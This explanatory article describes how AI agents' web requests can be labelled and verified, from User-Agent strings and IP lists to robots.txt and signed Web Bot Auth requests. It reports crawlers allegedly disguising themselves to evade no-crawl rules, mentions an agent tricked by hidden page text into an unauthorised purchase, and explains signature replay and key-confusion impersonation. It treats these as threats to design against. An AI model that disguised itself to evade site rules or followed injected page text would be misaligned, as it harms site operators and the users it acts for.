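# Labelling AI agents' web requests, payments and browser actions with machine-readable metadata

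## What a label can say about an agent, and where it can be attached

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take steps on the web towards a goal set by its user. It can open pages, fill in forms, call other companies' services and make payments. The company or person that runs the agent is its operator, usually someone other than the user. An agent's requests can look much like those of a person using a browser to the site that receives them. Labelling means attaching machine-readable information to an agent's requests, payments and browser actions, so that whoever runs the site can learn that an agent acted, who operates it or whom it serves.

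Websites have had automated visitors for decades, especially search crawlers, which work for the companies that run them. Now individual users direct bots too, as Lee points out in *The age of agents*. Each agent request therefore involves both the company that runs the agent and the user who directs it, and the site may not know who either is. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, writes in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) that agents act for millions of people, while servers deal with intermediaries that hide the user.

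### Alice buys a train ticket

Alice tells her agent to book a seat on a train from York to Edinburgh that arrives before noon on Friday 11 December, and to spend no more than £60. The operator's software passes her instruction to a model, together with a list of actions the model can choose from. The model outputs text, such as a command to open the rail company's search page. A program around the model reads that text and carries out the command in a browser. The model sends nothing over the network, so any label has to come from that program, the browser or a machine further along the network path.

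The browser now writes an HTTP request. HTTP is the protocol in which browsers and web servers exchange messages, and a request is mostly a short block of text. The first line names the page the browser wants. The lines below it are headers, each a name and a value, which describe the sender and the reply it can handle. In shortened form:

```
GET /trains?from=york&to=edinburgh&date=2026-12-11
Host: rail.example
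User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0) Chrome
Accept-Language: en-GB
Cookie: session=8f2c61
```

Nothing here mentions an agent. The User-Agent header, where the sending software gives its name, points to Chrome. An agent may present itself this way without meaning to deceive. It may run on Chromium, the open-source browser beneath Chrome, and use Chrome's name so that pages display properly. Meunier and Major (2026) explain this in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

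The request travels over an encrypted connection that ends at the first machine that answers for the rail company's address. For a large site, that machine often belongs to a content delivery network, a company with servers in many cities that accepts requests for the site, answers some from stored copies, blocks those it judges hostile and forwards the rest. Cloudflare, which runs one of the biggest, reported a 2025 peak of more than 129 million HTTP requests a second across millions of web properties. The content delivery network decrypts Alice's request, reads it and opens a second connection to the rail company's own server.

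The results come back and the agent picks a train. To apply Alice's railcard discount, it calls the rail company's API, an interface meant for programs instead of people, and sends a token showing that it has access to her account. Then it clicks "Buy". The click is an event that the browser creates inside the page, not a request, and a script on the page reacts to it, typically by sending a request of its own. Finally, the rail company passes the card details to a payment processor, which sends a message through the card network to Alice's bank, and the bank approves the £52 payment.

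### Who can read a label, and who can remove it

The purchase offers five places for a label, and different parties have access to each.

| Place | What could carry the label | Who can read it | Who can change or remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network connection | The sender's IP address, or a certificate that the sender presents when connecting | Address: every network on the route. Certificate: the machine where the encryption ends | Any proxy on the way; a content delivery network replaces the whole connection with its own |
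| HTTP header | A named line in the request | The content delivery network, any other proxy that decrypts the traffic, and the site | The same machines |
| API token | A string in a header or in the body of the request | The API's server and any machine that decrypts the traffic before it | The same machines, though the API will then normally refuse the call |
| Page event | A property of the click or keystroke | Scripts on the page, including other companies' scripts, and browser extensions | The software that drives the browser, and extensions |
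| Payment message | A field in the message | The payment processor, the card network and the bank | Any of them, when it rewrites the message for the next party |

Headers are the easiest place to put a label, since every request has them and web servers already inspect them, but they are also easy to lose. Meunier and Major write that proxies in front of a site "SHOULD NOT" strip signature headers, which in IETF language permits exceptions, unlike "MUST NOT". If a proxy does strip them, the rail company receives an unsigned request and can't tell whether the label was removed or never sent. Meunier and Major warn in the same draft that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender. The loss of an API token is obvious, because Alice doesn't get her discount.

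The content delivery network often checks signatures as well as forwarding requests. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, reports that in most deployments a proxy in front of the site verifies signatures, which spreads the work of fetching keys across all the sites behind it. The rail company then depends on the proxy's result. A click, by contrast, exists only inside the browser, so the content delivery network receives no record of it unless a script on the page reports it.

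### Five assertions

A label on Alice's purchase could make any of these statements:

1. Software acted: a program pressed "Buy".
2. A particular operator runs that software.
3. It serves a particular user, Alice, or at least the holder of a certain rail account.
4. It has permission to do certain things, here to buy one ticket from York to Edinburgh for up to £60.
5. It is asking for a certain reason, such as a purchase, as opposed to collecting fares for a price-comparison database.

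People often call all of these "identity", which causes much confusion. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) sharply separates two of them. Knowing which software sent a request tells a service very little about whether to allow it, and a service can establish that an agent has authority without learning who granted it. If the rail company sells tickets without names on them, it can sell one to Alice's agent knowing the fourth item and nothing about the third.

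The rail company needs different information depending on what it is worried about. In Flanagan's own example, which is close to Alice's, an agent books a trip and exceeds the budget, and somebody has to bear the cost. To settle who pays, the company needs a record of what the user authorised and what the agent then did. It needs much less information to keep its servers from overloading. Flanagan also raises a commercial worry. Some business models depend on users seeing advertisements or upgrade offers, and an agent can compare prices and complete a purchase without its user seeing either. A site with that worry may want only the first item, so that it can treat agents worse.

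The second item is also weaker than it sounds in many practical uses. In *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, Nottingham (2026) set out reasons sites might want bots to authenticate, and Meunier and Major examined what each case discussed by the IETF group requires. To limit a client's request rate, set access rules for it or group its log entries, a site needs only a stable identifier that it can recognise next time, not the operator's name. A domain name matters in two of the cases, one of which is matching a crawler to its entry in robots.txt, the file in which a site states which crawlers may fetch what.

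The term "the agent" is also ambiguous. Flanagan describes a session at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, on the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it. Alice's agent may be one of a million copies, and it may start a subagent to compare fares. A label that names the instance comes much closer to identifying Alice than one that names the product, which applies to every copy.

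The fifth item can reveal the most. Flanagan contrasts a list of airline sites someone visited, which is mildly informative, with an instruction to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the traveller to a job interview without the employer finding out. No single company in that transaction needs all of this information.

### Declared, proved and inferred

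Any of the five statements can reach the rail company as text with no proof attached. The agent's software could add a header containing the operator's name, but anyone else's software could add the same header. This is a self-declared label. It may well be true, and an honest operator loses nothing by sending it, but a site that gives an agent better treatment because of the label will do the same for any impostor who copies it.

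A digital signature removes that weakness for some statements. The operator generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. To sign a request, its software runs a calculation over the private key and the exact text being signed, which yields a short string. Anyone with the public key can check that the string fits the text, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce one that does. If a single signed character changes on the way, the check fails. Web Bot Auth, the IETF's draft protocol for automated clients, applies this to HTTP requests. Machines that decrypt the traffic on the way can still read the request, but they can't change the signed text without detection. For this reason, a related IETF draft from April (Sheffer, 2026) uses HTTP signatures between software services whose connections pass through proxies and load balancers.

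According to Meunier and Major, such a signature proves only that someone who holds a key published at a certain web address signed the covered parts of the message. It doesn't show whether the agent is benign, whether anyone authorised the request, or even who operates the agent. Their draft also lets an agent add a header stating its intent and sign that too. The rail company would then know which key holder claimed to be buying a ticket, but not whether the claim was true.

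A signature proves who made a statement, so its value depends on whether the signer is in a position to make it. If the operator signs "Alice allows up to £60", this proves that the operator wrote it. To prove that Alice gave permission, the signature has to come from Alice, or from a service where she has logged in and agreed. No one is similarly placed to confirm an agent's reason for making a request, and it is hard to see how cryptography could do more than show who stated that reason.

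Bearer tokens are a weaker and very common form of proof. A bearer token is a string that grants access to whoever presents it. The API can check that the token is genuine but not who is presenting it, so an intermediary that reads Alice's token can use it too. Engineers call this "replay", the reuse of a captured token or signature. Meunier and Major considered having each agent share a secret of this kind with every site. They rejected the idea because, although it works for a few partnerships, replacing the secret gets harder with each site added. They also warn that a signature repeatedly sent unchanged becomes, in effect, a bearer token.

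The rail company can also use a client's technical traits and behaviour to work out what kind of client it is, without the agent's help. This is called fingerprinting. Castle, which sells bot detection, lists the usual evidence, including traits of the browser, mismatches between a request's headers and its encryption settings, the pattern of pages visited and the reputation of the IP address. Akamai, which runs another large content delivery network, found that agents moved the mouse pointer directly to the target and clicked, often with gaps of two to three seconds between actions while the model produced its next step. But its classifier also flagged some people as agents, mostly those who opened a page, clicked one link and left. Such evidence can help establish the first statement and sometimes hints at the second, but it can't reveal that Alice's agent has a £60 limit.

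### Remote and local agents

How much the rail company can infer depends heavily on where the agent runs. A remote agent works through a browser or computer in its operator's cloud, so its requests come from a data centre. Data-centre addresses often belong to ranges that cloud providers publish, which is why Fullstory's *Agentic AI Blog* treats them as a sign of a non-residential visitor. If Alice checks her rail account on her phone in York and her agent logs in from Virginia five minutes later, the second login can trip an "impossible travel" check, which looks for logins too far apart for one person to have made both. Gradient, an investor in companies that build browser agents, counts this check among dozens of security mechanisms that test for a human being. Others assume that one device means one person, or that clicks arrive at human speed.

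A local agent runs on Alice's own laptop, often inside the browser where she is already logged in. The rail company receives her home IP address, her cookies and her usual browser settings. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* notes that agent traffic can resemble a person using the web, only faster. A local agent is the extreme case, because little apart from its behaviour on the page distinguishes it from Alice.

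Labels are also harder to attach to a local agent's requests. The operator of a remote agent controls the machine it runs on and can keep one private key on its own servers. With a local agent, either each request must be sent to the operator for signing, or a key must be stored on the user's device. If all copies of the agent share that key, anyone who extracts it can sign as the agent. If each copy has its own key, the key identifies the user's device, and Meunier and Major caution that a key tied to one person lets sites track that person.

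### How much traffic is automated

Bots made 35.49% of all HTTP requests on Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public traffic data. The figure is provisional and covers every type of request, including those for images and scripts.

Other estimates are higher, and they differ mostly in which requests they count. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) puts automated traffic at more than half. The headline measure on Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview* counts only requests for HTML pages, and PPC Land reported that bots made 57.4% of those in early June. Counting only pages raises the bots' share because a person's browser fetches dozens of files to display one page, while a crawler often fetches just the page.

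Among AI bots whose purpose Cloudflare classifies, TechnologyChecker found that 47.62% of third-quarter crawling collected training data and 3.66% responded to a user's action. Fortune (2026) cites figures from the security firm HUMAN Security showing that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. But *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same firm's report, notes that this traffic remained a tiny percentage of the total.

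All these shares rest partly on inference. On 24 September the bot share rose by about two points overnight, with jumps in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects a change in what Cloudflare classifies as automated, since traffic patterns in unrelated countries seldom change on the same day. An agent in Alice's own browser could easily be counted as human. Self-declared names would not correct the count, because Chrome was the declared browser for 78.6% of bot traffic in June, compared with 68.3% of human traffic.

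## Unsigned labels: User-Agent strings, address lists and proposed new headers

The rail company can try to identify an automated client without a signature by reading the name in the request's User-Agent header and checking whether the request came from an IP address that the named company uses. Websites already check search crawlers this way, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish names and address lists for their AI crawlers. This method works less well for agents that act for individual users.

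### The name in the User-Agent header

A User-Agent string is a row of product names, each with an optional version number, plus comments in brackets. Most browsers' strings begin with "Mozilla/5.0" for historical reasons, as http.dev's *User-Agent*, a technical reference page, explains. Many crawlers send a string that looks like Chrome's and put their own name somewhere inside it. Google does this for Google-Agent, its name for agents that run on its own servers and browse for users. In shortened form, the desktop string is:

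```
Mozilla/5.0 (X11; Linux x86_64) ... Google-Agent ... Chrome/W.X.Y.Z Safari/537.36
```

The letters stand for a version number. Page code can check the string for Chrome and sites can check it for Google-Agent, so an agent doesn't have to omit its own name for pages to display properly.

Any program can copy Google-Agent's User-Agent string. According to http.dev, a site that blocks clients by this header alone stops those that give their real names, while scrapers get through by sending an ordinary browser string.

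ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI feature that operates a browser for its user, gave no name of its own in this header, as the software developer Simon Willison found in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent* (2025). Willison set up a page that logged the headers of each request and asked the agent to visit it. The log for 4 August 2025 included these lines, the first of them shortened here:

```
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh; Intel Mac OS X 10_15_7) ... Chrome/138.0.0.0
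Sec-Ch-Ua: "Not)A;Brand";v="8", "Chromium";v="138"
Sec-Ch-Ua-Platform: "Linux"
```

The first line describes Chrome on a Mac. The other two are client hints, newer headers that give the same facts in separate fields, and they describe Chromium on Linux. Willison was using Firefox, so the agent had not copied his browser. A server that reads only the User-Agent would record a person using a Mac. Comparing the fields would reveal the contradiction, but not that the request came from OpenAI. Willison identified the sender from other headers in the same request, which contained a signature and the domain chatgpt.com.

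On the day of Willison's test, Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) described requests with the same User-Agent string, apart from Chrome's version number. Cloudflare attributed them to the AI search company Perplexity, which disputed this, according to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*. A site could not have used that string to tell an undeclared scraper from ChatGPT agent, or either of them from a person using Chrome on a Mac.

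### Checking the address

An IP address is harder to fake than a header because the server sends its reply to that address, so a sender who forges another company's address never receives the page.

The simplest check compares a request's IP address with a list published by the client's operator. OpenAI publishes a separate list for each of its named clients, including GPTBot, which collects training data, and ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages in response to users' questions. If a request arrives from 66.249.66.1 with the User-Agent string of Googlebot, Google's search crawler, the site can download Google's list and look for a range that contains the address. The range 66.249.64.0/20, for example, would match, because it fixes the first 20 of an address's 32 bits and covers the 4,096 addresses from 66.249.64.0 to 66.249.79.255.

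Each company maintains its own address list. *A JSON-Based Format for Publishing IP Ranges of Automated HTTP Clients* (Illyes, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes a common layout. Each file would give its creation time, the address ranges and, optionally, the services that use each range. Under the draft, operators should refresh the file at least every 24 hours, and sites should check it about once a day. A site's copy can therefore be a day or more out of date. If an operator gives up an address rented from a cloud provider and the provider assigns it to another customer, that customer can pass as the operator until the site has a corrected list.

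The other check uses DNS, the system that links domain names to IP addresses. Google describes it in these steps:

1. The site looks up the name for 66.249.66.1, a "reverse" lookup, and gets `crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com`.
2. It confirms that the name ends in a domain that Google uses for its crawlers and fetchers.
3. It looks up the address for that name, a "forward" lookup, and gets 66.249.66.1 again.

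The forward lookup is essential because whoever controls a block of addresses can choose the names that reverse lookups return, including names that end in googlebot.com. Only Google can make a googlebot.com name resolve to a particular address. When Willison's page received a request with the name YandexBot, a reverse lookup returned a yandex.com name, and Willison took that as confirmation without doing a forward lookup. The request was probably genuine, but a reverse lookup alone can't rule out a forgery.

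Even the full check can misidentify a request's sender when companies share a cloud. Google's instructions accept names under googlebot.com, google.com and googleusercontent.com, but some requests from Google's cloud customers also come from addresses with googleusercontent.com names. For instance, a website on Google Cloud that lets its users add outside news feeds can fetch those feeds from such an address. A site that accepts all three domains as "Google" may therefore be letting in another company's software.

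Sites also mistake real crawlers for fakes. According to TrustMyIP's *ClaudeBot verifier*, 18 of the 23 address ranges on Anthropic's list belong to Google Cloud and three to Microsoft's Azure. Some site owners look up the address of a request from ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, see that it belongs to Google, and block the crawler.

A server behind a content delivery network can run these checks only if the network passes on the visitor's address. Willison's server received the address in headers such as `Cf-Connecting-Ip`, which Cloudflare adds. A server that relies on such a header has to refuse connections that bypass Cloudflare, because their senders could put any address in the header.

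If Alice's agent runs in its operator's cloud, the operator can list the IP addresses the agent uses. Alice shares those addresses with all the operator's other users, so a match is evidence of which operator a request came from, but not which user. Such a list could not usefully include the home IP addresses that local agents use.

### What coding agents send

Coding agents, which write software for their users, often run on the user's own machine and fetch technical documentation from the web. Borysenko (2026), in *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, examined the requests of nine such agents and six AI assistant services, such as ChatGPT, which fetch pages from their companies' servers. Borysenko built a small documentation site, gave every tool the same instruction to get the documentation from its address, and logged what arrived. Each tool had three trials in February and March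 2026. The nine coding agents sent the following:

| Agent | Client named in User-Agent | Requests per prompt | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | Chrome, with `Aider/0.86.2` added | 1 | Fetched the page |
| GitHub Copilot | Chrome, with `Code/1.111.x` added | 1 | Fetched the page |
| OpenCode | Chrome | 1 | Fetched the page |
| Claude Code | `axios/1.8.4` | 1 | Fetched the page |
| Windsurf | `colly` | 1 | Fetched the page |
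| Antigravity | `Go-http-client/2.0` | 2 | Asked for headers only, then the page |
| Cursor | `got` | 2 | Asked for headers only, then the page |
| Junie | `curl/8.4.0` | 3 | Fetched several pages in turn |
| Cline | `curl/8.4.0` | 4 | Fetched the page, then looked for files describing the API |

Borysenko counts Aider and Copilot as the only two that identified their product. Counting Copilot is generous, since "Code" refers to VS Code, the editor it runs in, which people also use without an agent. Six of the others sent the names of general-purpose HTTP tools that many unrelated programs use. These look more like unchanged defaults than attempts at disguise. All six assistant services gave a company or product name, though Gemini's was only "Google". Anthropic's web assistant sent the name Claude-User, but Claude Code sent `axios/1.8.4`.

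Cline and Junie had identical User-Agent strings but different request patterns, and every tool's pattern stayed the same in all three trials. A site could use such patterns to guess which agent had visited. The guess would be fragile, because Borysenko tested one site with no login or bot defences, and a software update could change any of the patterns.

### How robots.txt depends on names

A site uses robots.txt to address crawlers by name. These lines ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay away and admit the one that supplies ChatGPT's search results:

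```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

The site's server does not enforce the rules in robots.txt. The crawler downloads the file, looks for its own name and applies the rules it finds there. In September 2026, about 13% of 668,523 websites in an HTTP Archive sample had rules for named AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

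The site has to know each crawler's name in advance, and companies change the names. 404 Media's *Websites are Blocking the Wrong AI Scrapers* (2024) reported that hundreds of sites had rules against two old Anthropic crawlers but none against the newer ClaudeBot. Anthropic replied that it had configured ClaudeBot to obey rules written for the old names, which only the crawler's operator could do. Anthropic has since listed separate names for training, search and fetching pages that users ask about, according to Search Engine Journal. It uses another name, Claude-Agent, for the browsers it hosts to complete users' tasks.

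It is unclear whether robots.txt applies to Alice's agent. *Crawler best practices* (Illyes, Kuehlewind and Kohn, 2026), an IETF draft, would require crawlers to obey the file, name themselves in the User-Agent header and publish their address ranges. But it defines a crawler as a client that works "without direct human initiation of individual requests". Alice started the task, but her agent chose each page.

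Google-Agent is one of a group of Google clients that generally ignore robots.txt because a user asked for the page. OpenAI likewise states in its documentation that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a user initiates its requests. OpenAI removed its earlier wording about compliance on 9 December 2025, PPC Land reported.

Tests from before and after that date are consistent with a change in practice. In August 2025, Cloudflare found that ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt and stopped when the file disallowed it. In Borysenko's trials a few months later, ChatGPT fetched a page without requesting robots.txt, though the file allowed access to that page. None of the nine coding agents requested the file. Among the assistants, only Claude and Mistral's assistant did, and Claude requested it at the same time as the page instead of checking it first.

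A person browsing the web doesn't consult robots.txt, and on one view software acting for that person needn't either. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes as a general principle that an agent should have the same access as the human it represents. Under that principle, the main option for a site that objects to agents is to block them, which requires recognising them first.

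### Headers for identity, user and purpose

The User-Agent header has room for a product name, but no standard place for the user or the purpose of a request. Bandara and colleagues would add five headers to supply this information:

| Header | Example value | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Identity | `claude/sonnet-4` | The agent's name and version |
| Agent-Represents | `user/anonymous` | Whether the user is anonymous, logged in or a subscriber |
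| Agent-Intent | `personal-use` | One of five purposes: personal use, search, training, commercial use or research |
| Agent-Auth | `Bearer` and a token | A token that links the agent to the user's existing account |
| Agent-Rate-Class | `free` | The level of use the agent expects to need |

Servers that don't recognise these headers would ignore them, so agents could start sending them immediately. But the categories are broad. Alice's agent would presumably send `personal-use` both when it compares fares and when it buys the ticket.

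*AI Content Disclosure Header* (Abaris, 2026) proposes the AI-Disclosure header, which sounds similar in purpose but applies to responses, the messages that a site sends back. It describes how far AI produced a page's content, on a scale from `none` to `machine-generated`. Alice's agent could learn from it that AI had written the rail company's travel guide, but the company would learn nothing about the agent.

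Bandara and colleagues pair their request headers with a new file, agents.txt, in which a site would set terms for each kind of agent. In their example, personal agents may read 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a day, while training crawlers need a licence. They argue that this is not an honour system like robots.txt, because the server can apply the matching rule automatically. But the server would choose the rule by reading Agent-Intent, which the agent's operator fills in, so a training crawler that sent `personal-use` would get the personal terms.

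Partly for this reason, they propose signatures, citing the Perplexity dispute as evidence that operators will change an agent's name to get around a block. Under their proposal, a signature would accompany Agent-Identity, and sites would check it against a registry of operators' public keys. They compare the scheme to DKIM, which mail servers use to check which domain signed an email. The stated purpose could still be false, but a site that later caught an operator lying would know whose requests to refuse.

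*HTTP Agent Profile (HAP)* (Dhir, 2025), an individual's IETF draft, would have agents identify themselves in a signed header. Its first version expired on 28 May 2026. Dhir considers User-Agent strings trivial to fake and address checks unreliable, because senders can route traffic through home connections or share a host with others. The profile has no field for purpose and does not require an agent to name its user. Browsers could send anonymous tokens as evidence that a person was present, and an assistant inside someone's browser could send both a token and a signature. Sites would treat requests with neither as they do now.

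When requests are signed, the descriptive information can also be kept outside the headers. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes putting an agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate in a file with its public keys. The rail company could read that file once and keep a copy, but it could not tell from a general description of the agent whether Alice's next request was part of a search or a purchase.

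## Signing each HTTP request with Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth lets a site check where a request came from without relying on the sender's IP address. The agent's software signs each request with a private key, and the site fetches the matching public key from a web address named in the request. The agent's operator and the site need no prior arrangement. The IETF working group adopted Meunier and Major's text as its own draft on 1 September 2026. It is not yet a standard, and this version expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it.

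Web Bot Auth uses the signing method defined in the IETF standard RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny). The standard specifies how to sign selected parts of any HTTP message, but leaves each application to decide which parts to sign, which algorithms to allow and where to find the keys. Web Bot Auth makes those decisions for automated clients.

### Building the signature

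Under RFC 9421, the signer lists the parts of the request that matter, writes them out in a fixed form and signs the result. The verifier reconstructs the same text from the request it receives. Signing the whole request byte for byte would be simpler, but the bytes often change on the way. A proxy may reorder the headers, change "Host" to "host" or convert the request to another version of HTTP without altering its meaning. Justin Richer argued in a 2025 mailing-list discussion that anyone who can count on the exact bytes arriving is better off relying on the encrypted connection.

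Suppose that the operator of Alice's agent publishes its keys at agent.example. To sign the search for trains, its software goes through five steps:

1. It chooses the parts to sign, called the covered components. Meunier and Major require either `@authority`, the site's domain, or `@target-uri`, the full address of the page. The signature must also cover the header that says where the keys are.
2. It sets four parameters. `created` and `expires` are times, in seconds since the start of 1970. `keyid` is a hash of the public key, which tells the verifier which key to use. `tag` is always `web-bot-auth`, which separates this signature from any others on the request.
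3. It writes the components and parameters out as a short text, the signature base.
4. It runs the signing algorithm over that text with the private key. With Ed25519, a widely used algorithm, the result is 64 bytes long.
5. It adds three headers to the request.

The signature base for Alice's search looks like this, with the last entry broken over several lines and the key's hash shortened:

```
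"@authority": rail.example
"signature-agent";key="sig": "https://agent.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig")
    ;created=1700000000;expires=1700011111
    ;keyid="k7Qx...";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The two times come from the sample request in the draft and fall in November 2023. The software never sends the signature base itself. It sends the request with these headers:

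```
GET /trains?from=york&to=edinburgh&date=2026-12-11
Host: rail.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig")
    ;created=1700000000;expires=1700011111
    ;keyid="k7Qx...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

`Signature-Agent` gives the address of the keys, `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers, and `Signature` holds the 64-byte signature as text. The label `sig` links the three headers, since a request can have more than one signature.

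The last entry in the signature base repeats everything in `Signature-Input`. If an attacker changed `expires` to next year or removed a component from the list, the signed text would change and the check would fail.

### Checking the signature

At a large site, the verifier is often the content delivery network. When Alice's request arrives, it does the following:

1. It reads the three headers. If they are malformed, it may reply with error 400, "Bad Request".
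2. It checks the tag, the list of covered components and the two times.
3. It looks for the key named in `keyid` among the keys it has stored for agent.example. If it has none, it downloads the operator's key directory.
4. It rebuilds the signature base from the request as it arrived.
5. It runs the algorithm's verification function on the signature base, the public key and the signature, and gets true or false.

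The verifier downloads an operator's keys on the first request and stores them, so later requests don't have to wait. The download is risky because an unknown sender chose the address. An attacker could give the address of a machine inside the verifier's private network, or of a server that sends an enormous file very slowly. Meunier and Major recommend that verifiers refuse private addresses and limit the file's size, the number of keys in it and how long they wait for it.

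In the third step, a verifier can also attribute a request to the wrong operator if it stores all public keys in one table and looks them up by `keyid` alone, even though two keys practically never have the same hash. Suppose a fare scraper publishes a key at scraper.example and sends a properly signed request, so the verifier stores the key. The scraper then signs a second request with the same key, but its `Signature-Agent` header says agent.example. The verifier finds the scraper's key by its `keyid`, confirms that the signature matches and records a visit from Alice's operator.

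The operator couldn't notice or stop this, because the verifier would never contact agent.example. The draft therefore requires verifiers to look up the address and key together. The verifier hasn't stored the scraper's key under agent.example, so it downloads agent.example's directory, doesn't find the key there and doesn't attribute the request.

Meunier and Major advise verifiers to distinguish three results:

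| What happens to Alice's request | Result |
|---|---|
| The signature fits, the times are valid and agent.example publishes the key | Verified |
| The signature arrives after its `expires` time | Invalid |
| A proxy has changed the domain, so the rebuilt text differs from the signed one | Invalid |
| The directory is offline and the verifier has no stored copy | Unverified |
| The directory is online but doesn't contain the key | Unverified |

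They recommend that sites treat "unverified" as one piece of evidence among others. Treating it as invalid could get all of an operator's agents blocked because of a fault at the operator's directory, while treating it as verified would let an impostor pass by naming a directory that never responds. After a failed download, the verifier may cache the failure for up to five minutes to avoid repeated attempts.

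### Finding the keys

The `Signature-Agent` header can point to keys in three ways, and a `type` parameter states which one applies:

| Type | What the address leads to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `directory` (the default) | A key directory at a fixed path on the named domain | `https://agent.example` |
| `jwks_uri` | A key file at any path | `https://agent.example/keys.json` |
| `cimd` | A document describing a client of OAuth, a standard for granting software access to accounts; the document contains the keys or links to them | `https://agent.example/card` |

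All three types lead to a list of public keys in the same JSON format. The fixed path for a directory is `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, and paths that start with `/.well-known/` are reserved for the domain's operator. On a shared host that lets customers upload files, any customer could put a key file at `https://host.example/users/mallory/keys.json`. The encrypted connection shows that the file came from host.example but not who put it there, so only the `directory` type ties the keys to a domain as a whole.

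The verifier must not follow redirects when it downloads these files. It also ignores anything after a question mark when it records the address, because otherwise an agent could add `?1`, `?2` and so on to the address of one key file and appear to be a new client each time.

With all three types, the address that the verifier fetched is the agent's identifier, and the key is only a means of checking it, because keys need replacing. `keyid` is a hash of the key, so a new key always has a new `keyid`, which can't be linked to the old one from the values alone. If the rail company identified Alice's operator by its key, it would no longer recognise the operator after each replacement. The address stays the same, so the company can keep a rate limit or a log entry attached to agent.example for years.

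The address is an unverified claim until the check succeeds, so Meunier and Major forbid verifiers to apply any policy to it before then. Without that rule, a rival could get agent.example blocked by sending thousands of abusive requests under that address with invalid signatures.

*HTTP Signature Keys* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026) proposes a `Signature-Key` header that would give operators more ways to supply keys. One of its eight methods puts the public key in the request itself. A verifier could then check the signature without downloading anything, but would learn only that the same key holder had returned, not which address the key belongs to.

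### What "verified" leaves open

Verification ties Alice's request to a key published at agent.example. Anyone who owns a domain can pass this check, including a scraper operator who has just registered one, so the rail company still has to decide whether to trust agent.example. The draft provides no way for sites to share information about an agent's conduct, and an operator with a bad record can move to a new domain. Meunier and Major accept these limits because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

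The signature also doesn't show whether Alice allowed the request. The operator's software would sign an attempt to buy a £90 ticket just as it would one for £52, even if hidden text on a web page had tricked the agent into it. A site that wants evidence of Alice's permission needs a separate delegation token.

The signature doesn't identify Alice either. The operator can use one key for all its users, in which case her requests differ from a stranger's only in their content. The draft excludes user authentication and proof that an anonymous person is present.

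A missing signature is not evidence about who sent a request, and some agents sign only some of their requests. The security company DataDome found that Meta began signing requests from its agent Muse around 12 October 2026, but that few of them had signatures (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*). A site that rejected every unsigned request with Muse's name as a forgery would have turned away mostly genuine requests.

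The rail company can ask for a signature by replying with error 403, "Forbidden", and an `Accept-Signature` header that lists what the signature should cover. An agent that supports the protocol can then sign the request and try again. Ordinary browsers don't respond to that header, so a site that demanded signatures from everyone would shut out its human customers. Meunier and Major let each site decide how to treat unsigned requests, and write that their protocol gives no grounds for treating them differently.

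### Replay

Alice's request was signed at 1700000000, and the signature expires at 1700011111, which is 11,111 seconds (just over three hours) later. Until then, anyone who gets a copy of the three headers can attach them to another request.

The signature covers only the domain and the address of the keys. The same signature is therefore valid for any request to rail.example, whatever its content, including a train search, a request for the account page or a booking form submission. The draft recommends a signature lifetime of no more than 24 hours, and its sample is well within that limit.

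Encryption hides the headers from people watching the network. Leaks are more likely to come from machines that decrypt the traffic, such as proxies, or from their logs. A thief could not get into Alice's rail account with the signature alone, because access requires her cookie. But the thief could collect thousands of fares in the operator's name, and the rail company's logs would show verified requests from agent.example.

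Covering more of the request narrows what a thief can do:

| Components covered in addition to the key address | What the captured signature still fits |
|---|---|
| `@authority` | Any request to rail.example |
| `@authority`, `@method` | Any GET request to rail.example |
| `@authority`, `@method`, `@path` | GET requests for `/trains`, with any stations and date |
| The same, plus `@query-param` for the two stations and the date | This search, possibly with extra fields added |
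| `@method`, `@target-uri` | This exact search |

The option in the last row gives the tightest protection, but its signature breaks easily. Some intermediaries reorder the fields after the question mark to make better use of stored copies, which invalidates a signature over `@target-uri`. Signing each field separately avoids this problem.

None of these components includes the body of a request, where a booking form's contents usually go. To protect the body, the agent must add a `Content-Digest` header containing a hash of it, and sign that header. The verifier must then check both that the signature is valid and that the hash matches the body it received. If it doesn't check the hash, an attacker can replace the body without invalidating the signature. Meunier and Major chose not to require the digest because most automated requests are GETs, and because agents would have to hold each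 body in memory to compute the hash before sending it.

Someone could also change the unsigned headers. For example, they could combine the operator's signature with a cookie for a different rail account, and the signature would still be valid. Backman and colleagues advise verifiers to trust only the signed parts of a message and suggest removing sensitive unsigned parts before processing it.

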